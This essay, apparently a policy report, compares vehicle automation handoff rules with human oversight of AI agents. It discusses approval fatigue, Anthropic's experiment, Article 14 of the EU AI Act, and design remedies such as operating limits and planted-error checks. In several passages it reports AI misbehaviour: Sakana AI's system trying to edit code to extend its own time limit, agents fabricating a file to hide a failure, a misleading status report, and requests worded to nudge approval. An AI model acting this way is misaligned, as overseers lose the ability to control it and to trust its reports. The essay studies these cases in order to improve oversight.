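The 97 per cent figure proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted somebody. An automated reviewer handled those instead and refused seven, about 1 per cent. A careful person might well approve 99 per cent of such requests too. Users may also reject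 a plan because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with safety.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved, but missed six that testers refused.

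Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. But fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, since even testers early in a session approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise alongside fatigue as a reason people approve things they should not. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work might do better.

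People also avoid permission requests altogether. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Auto mode's imperfect classifier is easier to defend when the alternative is no review.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

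In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

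Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on. An experiment in which people missed most of the dangerous commands casts some doubt on this advice. Such reviews could work if they are rare enough, and the reviewer expert enough, for each one to get proper attention.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a broader problem than approval fatigue. It extends Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user must do her own work while following a long, fast-changing record of the agent's actions and judging each request as an expert would. Few people can keep this up, so they take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable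 guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, people also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. Beginners may never acquire those skills.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan without reading it closely, and the developer counts her approval as a success when training the next version. Training then favours whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. These are easier to skim, so the next user reads even less. The developer can cause this unintentionally by measuring approval when it wants well-checked work.

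Each part of this is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on declining skills concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems, rather than people who supervise agents. Anthropic's experiment shows a decline within one session, which might disappear after a night's sleep. The feedback loop is a prediction. To test the main claim, researchers would need to follow the same supervisors for months, as IIHS did with Volvo drivers. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for more research on how these abilities decline in practice.

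Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. One is that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's usage data give the objection some support, since experienced users do change how they supervise, but it is unknown whether they supervise better.

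Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who argue that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. But they point out that users seldom study explanations in detail and may trust a wrong one. A better interface also cannot help someone who has been approving requests for six hours, or who lacks the expertise to judge them.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Defenders of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that safety rules require oversight now. Training AI on people's preferences may not produce such alignment, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

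Their remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own views before seeing the agent's. Employers could also plant errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic's experiment did. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. But planted errors measure whether reviewers notice problems, which a count of approvals cannot do.

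### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems.

The first paragraph requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively".

The second gives the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After Anthropic's experiment, a provider could hardly claim that approving requests without reading them is unforeseeable. NHTSA used similar reasoning about Autopilot.

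Under the third, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting. The provider may build them into the product, specify them for the customer to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore leave much of the work to its customers.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

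- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state"

The fifth applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

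Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike Germany's rules for robotaxi supervisors, it does not require a particular qualification.

Article 14 leaves out most of what Regulation 157 specifies. It does not set how long a person must have to respond, how the system should check that she is attentive, or what it should do if she never answers. It requires a safe state only when somebody presses stop, which does not help if nobody is watching. The provision on automation bias requires only that people remain aware of it, which the Volvo experiment suggests is a weak safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at every decision.

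Article 14 applies to a general-purpose agent only when its use makes it high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it has a listed use, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or marking exams. The list has exceptions for minor supporting tasks. Booking the commuter's flight is not a listed use. If her employer adapts the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent probably becomes high-risk, and the employer may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models contain no equivalent of Article 14. The article also does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through type approval.

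Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so no provider has to comply with it yet.

### Standards and company codes

The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. The standard could therefore supply some of the detail that Article 14 lacks.

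An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), already covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It addresses how control passes between a system and a person, what resources the transfer uses, and how to deal with uncertainty during it. This is unusually close to the subject of vehicle handoffs. But the specification is voluntary, and because it covers automated AI of every kind, it could hardly set one warning time for all systems.

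Companies also write rules for their own models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code that ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

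OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave, has a provision closer to a deadline. In the September 2025 version, a model working with significant autonomy must have a "shutdown timer", a duration or condition after which it stops unless a person renews its permission. The timer does not guarantee that the person has enough time to decide, or has read anything before renewing.

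| | Time limit | Attention test | Required safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | None | None | Yes, when a person stops the system |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | None in its stated scope | None in its stated scope | None in its stated scope |
| Microsoft's draft code | None reported | None reported | Must accept shutdown |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | On the agent's work, not the person's reply | None | Must stop when the timer ends |

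Regulators could require more. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified features that a law could make compulsory, including ways to interrupt and take over, approval rules that users set themselves, and a watch mode for sensitive tasks. Many products already have some of these features, but a developer can remove them, and they can quickly disappear if the product is withdrawn, as happened with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Feng and colleagues also warn that requiring users to watch does not ensure that they pay attention, and compare this with drivers using Tesla's FSD.

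Anthropic thinks it is too early to require particular forms of oversight, and argues that making people approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports its argument against approving every action. The experiment is not evidence against a rule that requires approval only for a few serious actions, or one that tests whether the person has understood the request.

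## Which vehicle rules could govern AI agents, and which could not

A law that required a person's approval for only a few serious actions would still have to answer the questions Article 14 leaves open. Several authors have suggested borrowing from the vehicle rules.

### What others have borrowed

Most writers who apply vehicle rules to AI agents have borrowed the idea of levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's taxonomy in 2025 to describe how autonomous an agent is, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as evidence that regulation can be based on such a scale, but uses a different scale for agents, taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That scale has five levels, defined by what the user does. At the lowest, the user directs all the work. At the fourth, the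 user is an "approver", who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on something serious. At the fifth, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Automation levels can mislead when people apply them to another field. A table in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) puts SAE Level 3 in the same row as a form of AI oversight in which the system acts unless a person vetoes it. But a Level 3 driver may read until the car alerts her to take over. A person who can only veto has to watch all the time, which makes her role much closer to that of a Level 2 driver.

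Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, borrows from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. It argues that liability should move from users to developers as users lose control. Responsibility could return to users at a "handoff" point, such as a prompt, if they are able to step in. The brief also recommends compulsory logs, and insurance on the British model.

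The principle is attractive, but the British Act relies on a regulator's authorisation, and nobody authorises agents. A driver is immune only if the regulator has authorised the feature she was using, so a court can look up what the car was supposed to do without her. An agent's user can switch from approving every command to approving none in the middle of a task, so a court would have to work out from the settings and the logs how much control she had at the time.

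None of these authors goes through the handoff rules one at a time or proposes the equivalents in this table as a set. Most of the equivalents are therefore extrapolations from the vehicle rules.

| Vehicle provision | What it does on the road | Nearest equivalent for an agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared operating limits | Keep the system to conditions it can handle | A list of permitted tools, data and amounts, enforced by separate software | Attempts to act outside the list, and how many succeed |
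| Advance notice | Gives the driver time to understand the traffic | Warning of a serious step, with the evidence needed to judge it | How long competent reviewers take, including the slow ones |
| Proof that the person is available | Detects a sleeping or distracted driver | A check that a qualified person is on duty, plus planted errors | Share of planted errors the reviewer catches |
| Safe default | Stops the car if nobody responds | A tested way to pause or undo each type of task | How often a pause leaves the work damaged |
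| Escalation | Makes a warning harder to ignore | Passing the request to another person | Time until somebody qualified answers |
| Lockout after neglect | Takes the system away from an inattentive driver | Suspending the reviewer's power to approve | Errors missed before and after a suspension |
| Event records | Show who was in control | A log of what the reviewer saw and decided | Share of actions that an outsider can trace to a decision |
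| Incident reports | Reveal patterns across many crashes | Reports of serious actions that nobody requested | Incidents per thousand hours of use |
| Honest naming | Stops drivers expecting too much | Claims about user control that match test results | What users think the agent will do without them |

### Limits, notice and attention

Operating limits probably transfer best. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the operational design domain directly to agents. In its example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on people in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit and allows the other two. Within its domain, the robot has an "autonomy envelope", which sets its level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint.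 If conditions get worse, the system can shrink the envelope instead of stopping all work.

Similarly, the authorisation scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires some agents to get approval for every consequential action and lets others act alone within a "bounded authority envelope".

Writing down the limits is harder. Experts can start from things like road type, speed and weather when they define a vehicle's domain, usually by hand, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes this as still challenging. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) found that nobody had extended the concept of a domain to AI in general, and proposes developing a new set of categories to do so. An agent's limits have to cover what its commands act on as well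 as which commands are permitted, because the same delete command might clear out temporary files in one folder and destroy a company's accounts in another.

An AI agent must not be able to change its own limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. The testers set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Unlike a car, which cannot change the map that shows where the motorway ends, a coding agent may be able to edit the file that contains its restrictions.

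Advance notice serves a slightly different purpose for an agent. In a moving car, the main constraint is time. An agent can often wait an hour for its user, but she may still not understand what she is approving.

Giving the person overseeing AI agents a full record of their work does not help, because it takes too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

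A good notice shows the few signs that would reveal a mistake. Passi and Singh watched a biologist check an agent's analysis of walking fruit flies by looking at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines on the plot rose and fell together, he would know without reading the code that something had gone wrong earlier. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied agents on websites designed to manipulate users, similarly recommends that a confirmation show what the agent inspected, so that the user is not approving on trust.

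A record of how the reviewer behaves is the closest equivalent to a gaze camera for monitoring her attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether she approves faster without rejecting more, whether she disagrees with the agent less over time, and whether she still asks for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such measures can stop working once they become targets. A reviewer who knows her employer times her can leave the window open for a minute before approving, much as IIHS's Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Checks that use planted errors are harder to pass this way, because she has to find the errors.

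### When nobody answers

Under Regulation 157, the vehicle stops if the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over. Bensalem and colleagues adapt this rule too, with a "minimal risk condition" that the system can enter when it leaves its domain. But stopping means different things for different tasks. Feng and colleagues, in their study of agent interfaces, ask whether an interrupted agent should abort immediately, finish its current step or undo what it has just done. A developer would have to choose an answer for each type of task and test it, as carmakers test their stopping manoeuvres.

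Agents have more ways to escalate than cars do. A car can only make its warnings more insistent, because the driver may be the only person in it. If the person overseeing an agent doesn't respond, the agent can send its request to a colleague who knows enough to judge it. A colleague who was available but didn't understand the request, such as one about a database, might answer quickly but would provide very little oversight.

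Regulation 171 locks drivers out of the system, whereas Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers give reviewers who miss planted errors a break, different work or retraining. This seems fairer, since someone who has reviewed requests all day may be tired rather than careless. But employers, like carmakers, would have a reason to avoid a strict threshold, because suspending a reviewer delays the work.

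### Records, reports and names

A Level 3 car's recorder can be simple, because at any moment either the system or the driver is driving. An agent's records are often scattered across its plans, its memory and the tools it used. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's later explanations of what it did can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, so the log should come from the software that carried out the actions. It should also contain the request as the reviewer saw it. Otherwise an investigator could establish that the reviewer approved a deletion, but not whether she could see from the screen that it was one.

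The American experience with Level 2 cars suggests that incident reporting for AI agents should, from the start, include data on how much the agents are used. Without that data, an AI company that monitors its agents closely would look worse than one that doesn't, as Tesla may have looked worse than carmakers without telematics. Passi and Singh would also give organisations that use agents a right to see the records relevant to an incident and have them independently reviewed.

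Companies should name and describe their agents honestly, because users rely partly on what a company tells them when deciding how closely to watch. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because they could approve serious actions and interrupt the agent. Passi and Singh object that users who can intervene may not know when to. A regulator could treat such a claim the way California treated the name Autopilot, and ask the company for evidence that ordinary users notice when the agent goes wrong.

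### An illustrative database migration

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent sends a database engineer 40 approval requests an hour, and each takes 90 seconds to review properly. That fills the whole hour, leaving no time for a break or a difficult case. In practice she will fall behind when eight requests arrive at once, because she can't review them in advance during a quiet spell. If she spends 15 seconds on each request instead, the work takes ten minutes an hour, and her approval count is no lower.

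Operating limits do the most to reduce her workload. The company lets the agent read the old database and write to a test copy without asking, and separate software prevents it from deleting the original or emailing customers. If these limits eliminate 28 of the 40 requests, she would spend 18 minutes an hour on the other 12. Even if they eliminated only half, she would spend 30 minutes on the rest and still have a reasonable margin.

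Advance notice lets the software combine the 12 remaining requests into three reviews, each covering a complete piece of work, because the agent planned many of the steps hours earlier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batching. If each review takes five minutes, she spends 15 minutes an hour on them, and she knows when the next one is due. Each review opens with the number of customer records before and after the change, and a sample of those that differ. The software takes these figures directly from the two databases, so they do not depend on the agent's account.

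To start a review, the engineer confirms that she is on duty. This proves only that she is there, so every working day the company also plants one error in a proposed change, which the software never carries out, even if she approves it. After two weeks she has seen ten planted errors. If the pass mark is nine, a reviewer who catches half of all errors would pass about 1 per cent of the time, but one who catches 90 per cent would still fail about a quarter of the time. A failure is therefore a reason to look more closely at her work, but weak grounds for disciplining her. The test is also much slower than a camera, which can detect within seconds that a driver has looked away. The company might learn of a bad fortnight only when it is over.

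The safe default depends on how far the migration has got. At first, customers are still using the old database, so if nobody answers, the agent can undo its unfinished batch and stop, which only delays the migration. Going back becomes harder once the company switches customers to the new database. If they place 200 orders an hour and nobody responds for 30 minutes, about 100 orders exist only in the new database, and somebody has to recover them before the company can return to the old one.

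The company therefore borrows a condition from Regulation 157, under which a Level 3 system cannot activate unless the driver is available. The agent may not begin the switch until two engineers have confirmed they will stay until the final checks are complete. During the rest of the migration, an unanswered request goes to the second engineer after 10 minutes and to a manager after 20, while the agent waits. The manager may stop the work but may not approve a change, because she cannot judge whether it is a good one.

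If the first engineer fails the planted-error test, the second takes over the approvals while she rests or retrains. In the meantime, the agent may prepare changes but not make them. The log records what each reviewer saw, how long she had it open and what she decided. If the company later discovers that two customers' addresses were swapped, it can find out whether the summary hid the mistake or the engineer missed it. That protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone and shows the developer what to fix.

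The company would report the swapped addresses and the agent's running hours to the developer, so that the developer could compare error rates across its customers. The developer could not sell the product as "hands-free migration", because the product needs a trained engineer for a quarter of every hour.

Of these changes, only the operating limits and the grouping save much time. The others show whether she uses the time well, or reduce the damage when she doesn't.

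### Where the analogy fails

Stopping can be dangerous on the road too, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* gives phantom braking as an example. But a stationary car is in a fairly predictable state. An agent that stops halfway through paying 500 suppliers leaves some paid and others unpaid, and if it has kept a poor record, restarting it could pay some twice. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, have no safe default once they are done, so the person has to decide beforehand.

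A single minimum response time also wouldn't suit all AI agents, because their tasks differ in how long they can wait. Regulation 157 can use one minimum of ten seconds because all the cars it covers do the same thing on similar roads, and because speed and braking determine how far they travel. An agent booking a flight can usually wait, whereas an agent responding to a break-in on a computer network may have less than a minute before the intruder copies the data. A regulator could instead require developers to measure how long competent people need to review each type of request and to allow for the slower reviewers. Tasks that can't wait that long would need a safeguard other than approval.

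The number of agents makes this worse. The engineer in the example needs 15 minutes an hour for one agent, so four agents would take up the full hour again. Agents can also create more agents, and the highest level in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows an agent to delegate limited authority to others. Kolt (2026), writing about the law of agency, argues that monitoring may not be effective when agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Requests can also arrive all at once, as Waymo's did during the power cut. If a cloud service fails, every agent that uses it may ask for help within the same minute.

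Attention is also weaker evidence of understanding when a person oversees an AI agent than it is in a car. The Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle could at least see the danger. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer could have studied the result for an hour and still approved it, because the mistake was visible only in the steps that led to it.

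The most serious difference is that an agent can report something false. A car that fails to recognise its limits issues no transition demand. An agent can similarly fail to ask for approval, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang note that it may be hard for an agent to determine reliably which actions are serious enough to need it. But an agent can also mislead its supervisor about the work. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded session in which a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. A supervisor who trusted the report would have tried to fix something that was not broken.

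That agent may have lost track, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain. They suggest testing for this by giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, and checking whether it reports that it cannot do it. Vehicle regulators have had little need for such tests, because a car's warnings are not written to persuade anyone. The tests may be essential for agents, because a reviewer usually learns what an agent did by reading what it wrote.

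### The case against relying on human oversight

If people supervise automation badly, it may be a mistake to build safety rules around their supervision. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Because the policies are written as if people could, they make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and let both the vendor and the agency escape responsibility for the harm.

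Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so effectively. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Green was writing about government algorithms, such as risk scores, before today's agents existed. Officials using a risk score must predict what someone will do, which is difficult with or without an algorithm. People reviewing an agent's approval requests often have an easier question to answer, such as whether a command will delete something. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so Green's first criticism seems to apply to agents too, at least when requests are frequent.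 Working conditions add to the problem. In 2025 Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

His second criticism also applies to vehicles. Tesla could answer complaints about Autopilot by saying that the driver was responsible, and several European authorities accepted the same argument about FSD's speed settings. An AI company whose product has an approval button can similarly say that the user who approved an action is responsible for it.

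One reply is that oversight fails because companies neglect what supervisors need. Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor must understand the system, see what it is doing, be able to direct it and be able to intervene in time. Developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, because these are easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to make that work easier to follow, and employers to give supervisors enough time, training and authority.

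These would be improvements, but Green thinks that better-designed oversight has limits, and nobody has shown how much it would achieve with agents. To find out, a company could follow his proposal by running the planted-error test before it puts an agent to work. If its trained reviewers still missed half the errors, the company would need a different safeguard.

Others would rely less on people from the start. In a personal essay, *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer compares having a person audit every AI decision to the 1865 rule that limited cars to walking speed. He prefers testing before release, live monitoring, and "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it misbehaves. His objection to auditing every decision is convincing, and Anthropic's data support it. But a circuit breaker is much like a minimum risk manoeuvre, and leaves the same problem that Kröger and Brettin found with stopped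 cars. Somebody still has to find out what went wrong and decide whether to restart the system.

In *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, London and Danks favour a flexible system modelled on how the United States approves new drugs. For agents, this could mean starting with narrow operating limits and widening them as evidence accumulates. Drug approval depends on the product staying the same after the trials, but AI companies change their agents every few weeks. A regulator would therefore have to decide which updates need a new trial.

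Green's proposal is closest to what RDW did with Tesla, when it made the company produce evidence before customers could use the system. The proposal would be harder to apply to agents. Public review makes sense for an algorithm that helps decide who gets a government benefit, but much less sense for an agent moving a company's own database.

### Regulating the interface

A narrower approach is to regulate what the user sees and can do. The law already does this for some software, for example by requiring marketing emails to have a one-click unsubscribe button. Feng and colleagues suggest starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to offer. Many agents already display their reasoning because users like it, but few show users whether the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, is still properly sealed. A rule requiring agents to show the state of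 the sandbox would therefore change more than a rule requiring them to display their reasoning.

They want national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that each required feature exists and works. They also want researchers to test how the features affect users, because a rule about interfaces can backfire. A law that required confirmation before every purchase would be easy to enforce, but it could lead people to approve more requests without reading them. An agent might also word its requests to nudge users towards approval, so the required feature would exist but offer little protection.

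Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a scheme closer to type approval. An independent body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating its highest permitted level of autonomy. The certificate would cover a particular version with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew it if any of these changed, much as a carmaker cannot freely change an approved type. Under this scheme, Anthropic might have needed a new certificate when it changed Claude Code's default reviewer.

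Certificates would show buyers how a developer intended an agent to work with people, but not how well those people would do their part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang acknowledge that an agent that needs approval may be about as risky as one that does not, if approving takes only one click. They would assign levels by measuring how much help an agent needs to complete its tasks. An agent could therefore earn a certificate that requires a human approver even if no one had tested whether approvers catch its mistakes.
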